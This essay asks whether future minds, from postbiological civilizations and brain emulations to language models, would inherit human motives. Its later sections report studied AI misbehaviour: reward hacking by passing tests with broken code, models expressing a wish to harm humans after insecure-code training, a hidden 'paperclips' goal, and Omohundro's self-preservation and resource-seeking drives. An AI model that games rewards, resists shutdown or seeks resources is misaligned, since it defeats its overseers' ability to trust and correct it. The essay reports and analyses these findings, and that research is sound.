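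Ćirković makes two better points in the same passage. He accepts that divergent goals and ideologies could cause conflict even without inherited dispositions, but observes that conflict does not entail aggression. Two civilizations that want the same star can negotiate, draw lots or go elsewhere. He also says that the burden of proof lies on anyone who thinks the main causes of war are not evolutionary. Torres does need to explain why minds without human aggression would fight, but Ćirković also needs evidence for his prediction that a whole class of motives will vanish.

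Torres had given such an account in Nautilus before the reply appeared. Scholars of international relations call it the security dilemma. Suppose my neighbour and I both want peace but neither can be sure of the other. I buy a weapon in case she attacks. She can't tell whether it is for defence, so she buys a bigger one, which makes me more suspicious. Torres says this spiral can greatly increase the probability of conflict "even in cases where all actors have genuinely peaceful intentions". A civilization might strike first at a neighbour that had done nothing, to prevent a later attack.

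The security dilemma requires only that each side wants to go on existing, for whatever reason, and is unsure about the other. Neither side has to enjoy fighting or hate strangers. Ćirković thanks Torres for detailed comments on the reply, but he does not discuss the dilemma in it. His claim that biological motives lapse without biology would answer it only if postbiological minds did not care whether they survived, which he never suggests.

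His practical arguments about war are stronger objections to Torres's case, and they don't depend on which motives anyone inherited. An invader would have to carry everything across interstellar space, while the defenders fought at home with overwhelming advantages in reconnaissance and supply. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the invader had come for, apart from the star itself. Plunder would make little sense anyway with billions of undefended stars available, and anyone who wanted to spread an ideology could do it more easily by radio than by conquest. He grants that a fanatical movement in the distant future might ignore all this, but thinks it improbable.

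Ćirković also criticises Torres's suggestion that someone might build weapons capable of destroying whole galaxies. Pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take all the energy in the mass of more than three thousand suns, and the destruction would last tens of millions of years. His argument is persuasive about galaxies, but Torres also mentions redirected asteroids, which might be enough to ruin a planet, and a frightened neighbour may not want to destroy anything larger.

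Philosophical Disquisitions raises a simpler objection, that colonies which share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about and little reason to care what neighbours two hundred light-years away are doing. That seems right about resources, but colonies might still fight out of fear, because distance also makes it harder to find out what the neighbours intend, and the security dilemma begins with that uncertainty. Still, the practical objections make interstellar war look much less likely than Torres suggests. They would apply equally if posthumans were as aggressive as we are, so they don't support the claim that aggression lapses.

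### The spaceship maximizer

In a part of the reply that bears more directly on that claim, Ćirković accuses Torres of stretching Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about what is possible for a single mind, and it does not follow that a large population of posthumans would contain every possible goal in equal numbers. He compares the paperclip maximizer with a "spaceship maximizer", a machine whose goal is to make as many spaceships as possible. Both are possible, but he argues that if they started with the same resources and came into conflict, violent or not, the spaceship maximizer would win easily. It would leave more progeny, in a broad sense of the word, and "fill the universe with its spaceship-maximizing values", while goals like making paperclips would gradually disappear.

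Ćirković is right about the orthogonality thesis, but he makes his point with an argument from selection. Torres's Nautilus article lists variation, heritability and differential reproduction as the basic conditions for evolution by natural selection, and none of them requires genes. The two machines have different goals, pass them on to their progeny and leave different numbers of progeny because of those goals. Natural selection in this general sense would therefore continue among postbiological minds, which contradicts the second step of the 2008 argument.

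Ćirković could reply that he meant only the legacy of past selection, which could disappear even if new selection began. This reply is consistent and may be correct for some motives. Sexual jealousy and favouritism towards relatives suit animals that breed in pairs and raise helpless young, and selection among self-copying machines might produce nothing like them. But the spaceship maximizer wins by expanding. In 2008 Ćirković explained that filling every available niche is only a consequence of natural selection, not an intrinsic property of life or intelligence. If selection continues, his explanation implies that postbiological civilizations will fill their niches too. They would have a drive to expand even though they did not inherit it from us, and his argument would no longer support his conclusion about empires.

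The example may also exaggerate how much final goals matter. A clever enough paperclip maximizer would realise that it needed spaceships to reach more metal, and would build them. The two machines might then spread at about the same speed. That would undermine Ćirković's prediction about which goals survive, but it would make expansion more likely, because even a mind that didn't want to expand for its own sake would do so.

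In the reply, Ćirković calls expansion a "default position" because it has helped species to survive so far, though he allows that this rule may fail for postbiological beings. In 2008 he wrote that interstellar colonization should not be a default hypothesis. The two views are compatible, because in 2008 he was predicting what civilizations do and in the reply he is advising humans what to do. But if expansion is the best way to survive, any civilization that wants to survive has a motive to expand, whatever its ancestry.

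Selection might also favour peace. A commenter on *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (philosophytorres, 2017), the LessWrong post in which Torres announced a draft of the article, argued that a civilization of a dozen very different species on good terms would have a dozen kinds of technology and ways of seeing the world. This variety would give it a great advantage over uniform rivals, and being used to strangers would make it less likely to attack them. If so, aggression might fade because aggressive civilizations lost contests, rather than because contests had stopped.

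To defend the city-state, Ćirković must explain why the expanders would not outnumber everyone else. Ćirković and Bradbury expect evolution to become intentional and "quasi-Lamarckian", meaning that civilizations would choose their own changes and pass them on. Deliberate choice would make change faster and less random, but civilizations that chose growth would still come to outnumber those that didn't. In 2008 he also argued that civilizations would foresee the waste in Robin Hanson's picture of colonists racing outward and exhausting what they pass, and would commit themselves early to another course. That would work if all of them made the commitment and kept it. Finally, he borrows Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. They would have to reach the offender in time, which over interstellar distances would probably mean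 keeping forces spread across the galaxy.

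## Motives carried over by copying a brain

Ćirković's argument is weakest for uploads because copying a brain also copies the machinery behind its motives. In 2012, Bostrom gave three ways to predict what a superintelligent mind would want, including "predictability through inheritance". If engineers make a digital mind directly from a human template, it might inherit the template's motives and keep some of them even after enhancement makes it superintelligent.

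Bostrom warns that this inference needs caution because the goals could easily be corrupted during uploading, or later while the mind is running or being enhanced, depending on how people go about it. He doesn't say which goals would be most at risk, but an earlier technical study helps to answer that. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how a brain might be copied and what could go wrong.

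### From a brain to a running program

The first step is to scan the brain, and the main method under consideration destroys it. Technicians would preserve the brain by freezing or chemical treatment, slice it, and image the slices at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which is fine enough to trace the thinnest nerve fibres and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. The scan would miss anything the brain held only as ongoing activity, so the copy would probably not remember the time just before the scan. If a woman had decided that morning to forgive her brother, her copy might wake up without that decision. Her older motives should survive this particular loss, since people have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in icy water that temporarily stopped their brain activity, and were still themselves.

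Next, software has to turn the images into a model by tracing each cell, identifying its type and estimating how strongly each synapse acts. Errors at this step could distort almost any motive, because electron microscopes reveal little about chemistry. Neuromodulators are chemicals that adjust how neurons respond to other signals. Scientists knew of more than 200 in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to find more. They thought a model would probably need to include all neuromodulator interactions, since neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception. If the model's settings were wrong, the woman might remember everything she used to enjoy but take little pleasure in it. An error involving dopamine, which may help to strengthen synapses during learning, could leave her present wants unchanged but alter what she later came to want.

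Nobody knows how detailed a copy of a brain must be to carry over its motives. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, from broad functions down to quantum physics, and experts at their 2007 workshop mostly thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Level 4 tracks the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5 adds modulation, among other things, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters. One participant, John Fiala, thought level 4 was the lowest that could capture what is specific to an individual brain. If he was right, a level 4 copy might be recognisable as a particular person but have the wrong moods.

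The third step is to run the model. Synapses have to keep changing as it runs, because that is how a brain learns. Some of the spines that carry synapses change within hours or days, although most are stable for months. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation meant to work for only a few days could probably leave out the growth of new neurons, but that the remodelling of existing connections is likely to matter for learning. A copy without this remodelling might keep all its old attachments but be unable to form lasting new ones, and nobody would notice the problem on the first day.

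Finally, the emulation needs a body and a world. A body model turns the brain's signals into movement and sends sensations back. It also has to supply the chemistry that makes the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, produce hunger and thirst. Leaving some of that chemistry out would weaken appetites, much as missing hormones weakened Tomas's desire. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that up to about 2,500 compounds are relevant, and expect them to be simple to simulate compared with the brain. If the programmers left out the spinal cord, the woman would still want to walk but would have lost much of her learned control of her body. Learning to use a generic replacement might take her months. She would also need surroundings, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. In a virtual world with nobody else in it, she would have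 very little opportunity to act on love or rivalry.

Sandberg and Bostrom also list criteria for a successful emulation. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour without reproducing any particular person, so it would presumably have ambition and affection but no attachment to a particular person. An "individual" emulation resembles the original brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. It should also respond correctly, but the criteria don't explicitly mention motives. A copy could easily resemble this woman more than anyone else and still care less about her children than she did.

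### What researchers can copy so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since the roadmap. It defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that produces the behaviour through other causes is a simulation. A connectome, or complete wiring diagram, shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect one another in a living animal, so it is neither an emulation nor a simulation.

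The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how large the gap is between mapping a nervous system and reproducing its behavior. The worm has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Almost four decades later, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Current models reproduce the worm's zigzag crawling and some simple responses to its surroundings, but not its full behavior, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

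Work on the fruit fly has gone further. Researchers have finished connectomes of a whole female brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and of a male's entire central nervous system. Whole-brain models have correctly predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming. But what a fly wants depends on more than its circuits. Hungry flies often choose cooler places than well-fed flies do. After mating, a female temporarily refuses males, partly because of proteins in the seminal fluid. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models in general still largely leave out neuromodulation, so a model might include a fly's feeding circuits but not what makes it hungry.

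There is no complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain at this resolution. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Both samples come from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so neither includes the hypothalamus.

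Cost is one obstacle to copying a brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Artificial intelligence has since made proofreading much cheaper, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it now costs about as much as imaging for volumes of a cubic millimetre. Checking whether a copy behaves correctly may be harder to speed up. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each one. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

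The size of a simulation alone does not show progress toward copying a brain. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with about as many neurons as a human brain, taking fifty days to compute one second of activity. His program generated the connections as needed, so the network was not a copy of anyone's brain and did not inherit anyone's motives.

### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson assumes that the copying has worked and calls the resulting emulations "ems". He predicts how ems would live by applying what social scientists know about people, which makes sense only if ems stay recognisably human.

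The best reason to expect a copied brain to keep its human motives, at least at first, comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. It argues that copying a brain requires detailed knowledge of its parts and how they interact, but very little understanding of how those parts produce thought. Engineers could therefore copy a jealous man without knowing how to make him less jealous. They could try random changes to the copy, but most would presumably do harm.

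People might eventually learn how to redesign a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect emulations (ems) to be ideal for experiments, and a researcher who damaged one copy could start again with another. The researchers could be ems too. Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two on the calendar, but ems would live through millennia in that time, so they could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem. Human nature could last through the whole era only if redesign is very hard or hardly anyone wants it.

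Hanson expects most ems to earn barely enough to keep them running, because anyone who can copy a good worker cheaply has little reason to pay more. He points out that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. He also expects the economy to double every month, week or day, or even faster. His best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, since most ems would be copies of a small number of exceptional humans. If so, ems would inherit their motives from an unusual group, probably one with a strong appetite for work, and even perfect copying could produce a population much less varied than humanity.

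Low wages might also change the values of ems, even if each em was an accurate copy of someone rich. Hanson observes that subsistence farmers tend to have values more like those of poor or conservative people today, and cites studies linking a nation's culture to its wealth. Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected that income and conservatism are almost unrelated. Hanson replied that he had explained in the book what kind of conservatism he meant.

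That exchange comes from a longer debate that Caplan published on Econlib, an economics website. He first complained that Hanson claims to avoid philosophy of mind but quietly assumes that ems are as human as we are. As evidence, he pointed to how little Hanson's book covers biological humans, who would become extremely rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how many children they would have, how they would compete for status, and what would happen to religion. Hanson answered that he used words like "people" for ems because anything else would be unreadable, and that very little happens to biological humans during the em era. Caplan is right that Hanson has to assume something about ems, but to predict their behaviour, Hanson needs to assume only that they act as people do, whether or not they feel anything.

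Their sharpest disagreement was about work. Caplan asked why the owners of ems wouldn't motivate them with hunger, pain and the threat of sudden death. Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, and that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical labour. Employers who want creativity or initiative usually rely on other motives. Caplan answered that the research behind this concerns workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they did difficult work quickly in fear for their lives. Slave owners had trouble telling which workers were slacking, so harsh quotas often punished people who were doing their best. Caplan thinks owners would know much more about their ems, because so many would be copies of the same few people.

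Backups would strengthen Caplan's case. An owner who killed a human slave lost a worker, but an owner who deleted an em could restore it from yesterday's copy. But an owner free to copy almost anyone could choose somebody who loves the work, and that might be cheaper and more reliable than terror. Both men assume that ems inherit human motives, since terror requires a dread of pain or deletion and Hanson's alternative requires pride or interest in the work.

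Hanson's "reasonable hope" for biological humans is that they become the retirees of the new world. Ems might be reluctant to rob or kill them if both groups shared legal and financial systems and many ems kept direct social ties to humans. Caplan replied that if each generation of ems had even a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be around 40%, which implies about a hundred generations a year. Hanson said he was offering a hope, not a guarantee, and could say little about what came after the em era.

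Caplan counts every generation as a new and independent risk, but ems need not have generations like ours. If most of them are copies of the same few hundred people, and those people are fond of their human relatives, the risk might stay low for a long time. It could be high from the start if one widely copied person resents humanity. Much depends on whom people choose to copy, and on whether the copies' affection for humans lasts through centuries of very little contact.

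Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on the debate, pointed out that human populations used to grow because people wanted sex. Copying an em involves no such pleasure, so he asked who would want so many. Another reader, Mark Bahner, suggested that a million times as many researchers could speed up work on batteries or cancer. If he is right, the number of ems would depend on how useful they were to whoever paid for the computers.

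Caplan was most scornful about growth. Even if ems arrived, he thought a one-in-a-million chance of the economy doubling monthly was generous. Hanson compared this to doubting earlier accelerations, such as the change from farming to industry. The dispute has less bearing on motives, since slower growth would not in itself make a copied mind less human, though it would give the copies more calendar time to change.

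### Minds modelled on their makers' brains

The philosopher Susan Schneider considers a looser kind of inheritance. Her chapter *Alien Minds* names a class of "biologically-inspired superintelligences", which she thinks may be especially important among aliens. Her essay *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020; first published in 2016) describes superintelligent machines whose thinking is roughly modelled on biological brains. She suggests that we might understand their structure in outline, and that they "may even retain goals that biological beings have, such as reproduction and survival".

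Such a machine would copy a brain's general design but not any individual's detailed wiring, so it would be much less certain to inherit motives than an emulation would. Engineers could copy the way a brain stores memories and leave out what causes hunger. Schneider's two examples are also hard to use as evidence, since few humans want reproductive success for its own sake and a machine might protect itself only as a means to something else.

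Even if these machines started with familiar goals, Schneider does not expect that we could predict them for long, because they could rewrite their own programs and might quickly become unrecognisable. Some might keep a mind like that of the species they were modelled on by setting a "design ceiling" on their own development. But she gives no reason to expect most of them to do this, and a machine would have no motive to preserve its resemblance to its makers unless it already valued it. She also thinks efficiency might lead a superintelligence to eliminate consciousness. It could then still pursue a goal copied from living creatures, but without feeling any desire.

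Schneider and Hanson differ mainly about how easily a brain-like mind can change. Schneider assumes that a superintelligence understands itself well enough to improve itself. Hanson's ems begin as people, and people don't know how their own brains work. Schneider's view becomes more plausible for ems once some of them understand how their brains work.

### What speed, copying and editing change

A faithful copy in a virtual body (case B) could lead much the same daily life as the person it was copied from. In case C, the copy can also be sped up, duplicated and edited.

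Running an emulation faster would not change the mechanism of its motives, but it would change how often anything triggers or satisfies them. For a father running a thousand times faster than his daughter, a ten-minute telephone call would last almost a week. He might love her as much as ever and find it nearly impossible to talk to her. Distance could also make it hard to talk to other fast minds. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the computers running one emulation at normal speed must be within about 300 kilometres of each other for signals to arrive as quickly as they do in a brain. At a thousand times that speed, the limit falls to 300 metres. Even at the speed of light, a message to the far side of the Earth would take more than a minute of the sender's time to arrive. Fast emulations would probably make most of their friends among those running nearby at the same speed, and their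 older loyalties might fade from neglect.

Copying creates conflict when a motive is directed at something that can't be shared. Two copies of a married man both love his wife and remember buying the house, so they become rivals. Copying also removes some of the usual reasons to fear death. Bostrom notes that software agents able to duplicate themselves need not care much about preserving any particular copy, provided that something carries on their goals. But an emulation would begin with a human fear of death, and might be terrified of deletion even if an identical copy kept running. Whether the copy's survival ought to comfort him depends on what makes someone the same person.

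Of the three, only editing changes the machinery directly. Bostrom imagines advanced software agents that swap memories, download skills and alter their own personalities until the population is more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate people. He suggests that it might then make more sense to tell them apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. Such minds would not necessarily inherit all their motives from one progenitor.

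Some changes to motives would be accidental. An edit meant to improve concentration might also weaken affection, as might a faulty scan. In case B the damage would be confined to one person, whose friends might eventually notice. In case C an employer might make a million copies before anyone noticed, and there would be no unaltered version to compare them with unless somebody had kept the original file.

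## Motives learned from human records

An artificial mind trained on human records (case D) starts from what people have written, whereas even a faulty emulation starts from somebody's brain. Case D is also the only kind of artificial mind researchers can already examine, because large language models such as GPT-4o and Claude are early examples of it.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its settings until it is good at predicting what comes next in a vast collection of books, articles, forum posts and conversations. Predicting what people write often requires some grasp of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that the researchers began and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only pretraining completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her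 for a job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for his whole career, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to represent David's ambition.

In post-training, developers train the model to give helpful and accurate responses and to avoid harmful ones. Marks and colleagues regard the resulting assistant as a character that the model writes, much as a novelist would. On their account, the model learns a huge range of characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them. The assistant could acquire ambition or affection this way, without a body or genes, because people who felt them wrote about them. Such a motive would count as inherited if the model really has it.

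A language model might describe a motive, consistently act as if it had one, or actually have one. Describing a motive is the easiest of the three. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it explained that sweet fruit had given "our ancestors" quick energy and that "our bodies" still treat sugar as precious. This doesn't show that the model craves sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. A model's statements about its own wants are weak evidence that it has them, because a good predictor of human text would sound human whether or not it wanted anything.

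We can show that a model acts as if it had a motive only if its choices fit together across many situations. To show that it actually has one, we would also want to find something inside the model that produces those choices and does the other things motives do in people, such as making them try harder. Neither kind of evidence would show whether the model feels anything.

### Whether a model's choices fit together

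In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which they preferred, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions and put the options in both orders.

They then looked for a single scale that would explain each model's answers. Every outcome gets a score that varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is:

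P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the gap between two options' scores into the probability that the model prefers one to the other. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives about 84%. If a model answered haphazardly, no set of scores would predict held-back answers. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The largest models chose in circles in less than 1% of sampled triples, whereas coin tosses would do so in a quarter of them. An example of a circle is preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10 and $10 to a kayak. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

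Some of the preferences look human. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums one to sixty months later, and it discounted the future as people tend to, steeply over the first months and more gently after that. It can't spend the money and doesn't live through the months, so it probably picked up the pattern from human writing that either shows people's impatience or describes it, as economists do. More capable models also had preferences more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

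Other preferences have no obvious human source. Some models moderately favoured outcomes in which systems like themselves multiply, although few humans have an equivalent goal. GPT-4o also seemed to value lives differently by country. For each country the researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is a number of lives. Setting the value of N American lives equal to that of one Japanese life gives:

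N = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US)

For GPT-4o, N was roughly 10. The exponential can turn a modest gap between scores into a large ratio of lives.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries only because it had to choose. They asked it to compare the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and its answers again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, it chose that option every time. They also gave opinion surveys to five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

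Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in software logs, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the outcomes in much the same way each time. None of these checks let the models decline to choose, but the researchers counted a model as having no preference if it picked "A" whichever outcome came first.

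GPT-4o probably leans slightly towards some countries when it has to choose. That is weak evidence for how it would act if it could treat them equally, and for the claim that it values one life at ten times another. The neutral answers don't prove that it values lives equally either, since post-training may have trained it to give them. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in narrower cases, and they don't claim that surveys of models are worthless.

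### When something depends on the choice

A person who spends Saturday in the garden gives better evidence that she likes gardening than one who only says so. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 20 models, including GPT-5.4, from ten providers by making each model start on the task it chose.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. With output length held equal, models usually chose the smaller number more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. As far as anyone knows, models don't get tired. Wang and colleagues point out that developers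 often reward models for doing tedious work, so training doesn't obviously explain the aversion. It could plausibly come from the large amount people have written about how dull such work is, but nobody has shown that it does.

In another experiment, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then wrote questions that would prompt similar pieces. They mixed these "leisure" questions with 180 real ones from Quora. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best and disliked giving ethical judgments and recommending products. The preference was usually strong enough for a model to choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite 97% of the time. Because the leisure questions were based on what models tend to write anyway, the result may only show which text they are most likely to produce, rather than a wish for free time.

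Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, would work harder for things they preferred. They first had each model choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were very consistent, and a single scale for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of the held-back answers.

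Then the models wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
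| A plea to make a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The second shows that the models could do better work, and the last shows that they did not simply ignore the prize. A person who cared about the outcome and believed the sponsor was real would probably have tried harder. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, or their preferences may affect only how they answer questions about preferences. In either case, consistent choices are not enough to establish a motive.

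The two studies are compatible. In Wang's experiments the task itself attracted or repelled the model, but in Zhou and Ackerman's the reward was a distant event that somebody else would bring about. A model could have something like preferences about what it does next without having any about how the world turns out.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have looked for the internal causes of such choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity on the stories for each emotion, then removed what the emotions had in common, which left a distinct pattern for each one. The patterns did not depend only on emotional words. For example, a pattern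 linked to fear grew stronger as the dose of painkiller a user mentioned taking rose to a dangerous level, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

The researchers then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that produced more of the "blissful" pattern tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those producing more of the "hostile" pattern tended to score lower (−0.74).

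To test whether the patterns caused the choices, the researchers added them artificially while the model read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" pattern raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, adding a pattern generally moved scores in the same direction as its earlier correlation with them.

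This is the best evidence so far that a language model has something like a human motive, because it identifies part of the mechanism. The mechanism also resembles human emotion in its structure, since the main differences among the patterns matched how people rate emotions, first by how pleasant they are and then by how intense.

The model's emotion patterns mostly follow whichever emotion matters to the passage at hand. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant and found no convincing sign of one, though the model might reconstruct such a state from earlier text when needed. A hungry person, by contrast, stays hungry while reading a cheerful letter. The model also uses these patterns for people in stories, so they may be closer to a novelist's understanding of anger than to being angry. The researchers say that their results do not imply that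 the model feels anything.

They also expect models to learn concepts of hunger and fatigue, but models acting as assistants rarely express either outside role-play. A language model has none of the bodily mechanisms behind human motives, so their absence can't explain why it expresses concern more often than hunger. The more likely explanation is that concern, unlike hunger, helps it play a helpful assistant.

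### Human character by default, or no wants of its own

Anthropic says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" in AI assistants and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. Marks and colleagues support this with evidence that training a model in one behaviour can change others. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm humans, which nobody had taught them. This makes sense if the model learns what sort of character would write such code, because someone who slips flaws into other people's software is more likely to be malicious. The malice did not appear when the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Human traits seem to be linked, so a developer who changes one may change others by accident.

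Human records also contain motives that no human has had. When researchers began a line of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think it came from depictions of dangerous AI. A mind of type D could pick up the goal of a mind of type E because people had written about it.

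The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people expect too much human motivation in AI systems. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that evolution and training select for different things. Evolution selects whole organisms, which leave descendants only if they survive long enough, so survival shaped everything animals can do. Training selects settings that do well on tasks, regardless of whether the system continues to exist. Drexler argues that this produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that the system applies its intelligence when given a task or a role. Boudry takes a similar view in *What Does AI Want?*, saying that a language model will sit there forever if nobody asks it a question.

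Ćirković argued in much the same way, but Drexler allows that models could acquire a missing motive through what he calls the "mimicry channel". They learn from people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns. He says the patterns depend on context and are easier to modify than an animal's drives. He and Marks therefore agree that models pick up human patterns, but it remains an open question how firmly fixed those patterns are.

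Some evidence supports Drexler on both points. The emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 did depend on context. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 questions to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But human desires can also change quickly, as the men on androgen deprivation show. And a pattern that depends on context can still govern most of what a system does if the context seldom changes, as with an assistant that spends nearly all its time in that role.

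Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals because people select both for usefulness. The comparison may support the inheritance of human motives more than he intends. Breeders began with wolves that already felt hunger and fear, and dogs still feel both. Developers likewise begin post-training with a model that has already learned human patterns.

### Aims with no biological ancestor

Training can also produce aims that come from neither our biology nor our writing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers strengthen whatever behavior earns a high score. The model may then learn to raise the score without doing the job, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Researchers call this reward hacking. People who cheat in exams usually want the qualification or somebody's approval, but the model may have no aim beyond the score.

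A model trained with rewards may not want a high score. Drexler points out that a reward in training is an adjustment to the model's parameters, and that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. A model that hacks rewards could be repeating habits that used to score well. Human and non-human influences can also combine in reward hacking. Sofroniew's team found that emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect how often it hacks rewards.

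This makes it hard to trace where a given disposition came from. All 20 models in Wang's study tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They could have learned this from the writing of tactful people, which is common throughout the training text, or from post-training, where developers often reward answers that human judges like.

If the models learned this disposition from tactful people, they inherited it from humans without biological descent. Motives may be able to pass to a successor through culture alone. The evidence is strongest for preferences among tasks and for the influence of emotion concepts on choices. It is much weaker for lasting desires. When Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for an outcome they preferred, they found no sign of it.

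## Motives a successor would reason its way to, and those it might rewrite

A successor could also behave as if it had a human motive without inheriting one from a brain or from human writing, because it had worked out that the behaviour would help it achieve its goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), about the paper, he imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and generally behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that people in his audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute the argument, but that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily.

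### Similar behaviour from different goals

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares such agents to drivers with different destinations who nearly all have to stop for fuel.

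Even a modest goal could lead a machine to gather a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there really were 32. But he expects unlimited expansion mainly from a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can travel through space using few resources. Without the technology, or if competitors had already claimed everything, expansion might not be worthwhile.

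Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word misleadingly suggests an inner tug, like hunger. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The sand-counting machine of case E would likewise guard its power supply so that it could keep counting, and it would stop behaving like us whenever the behaviour no longer helped it count.

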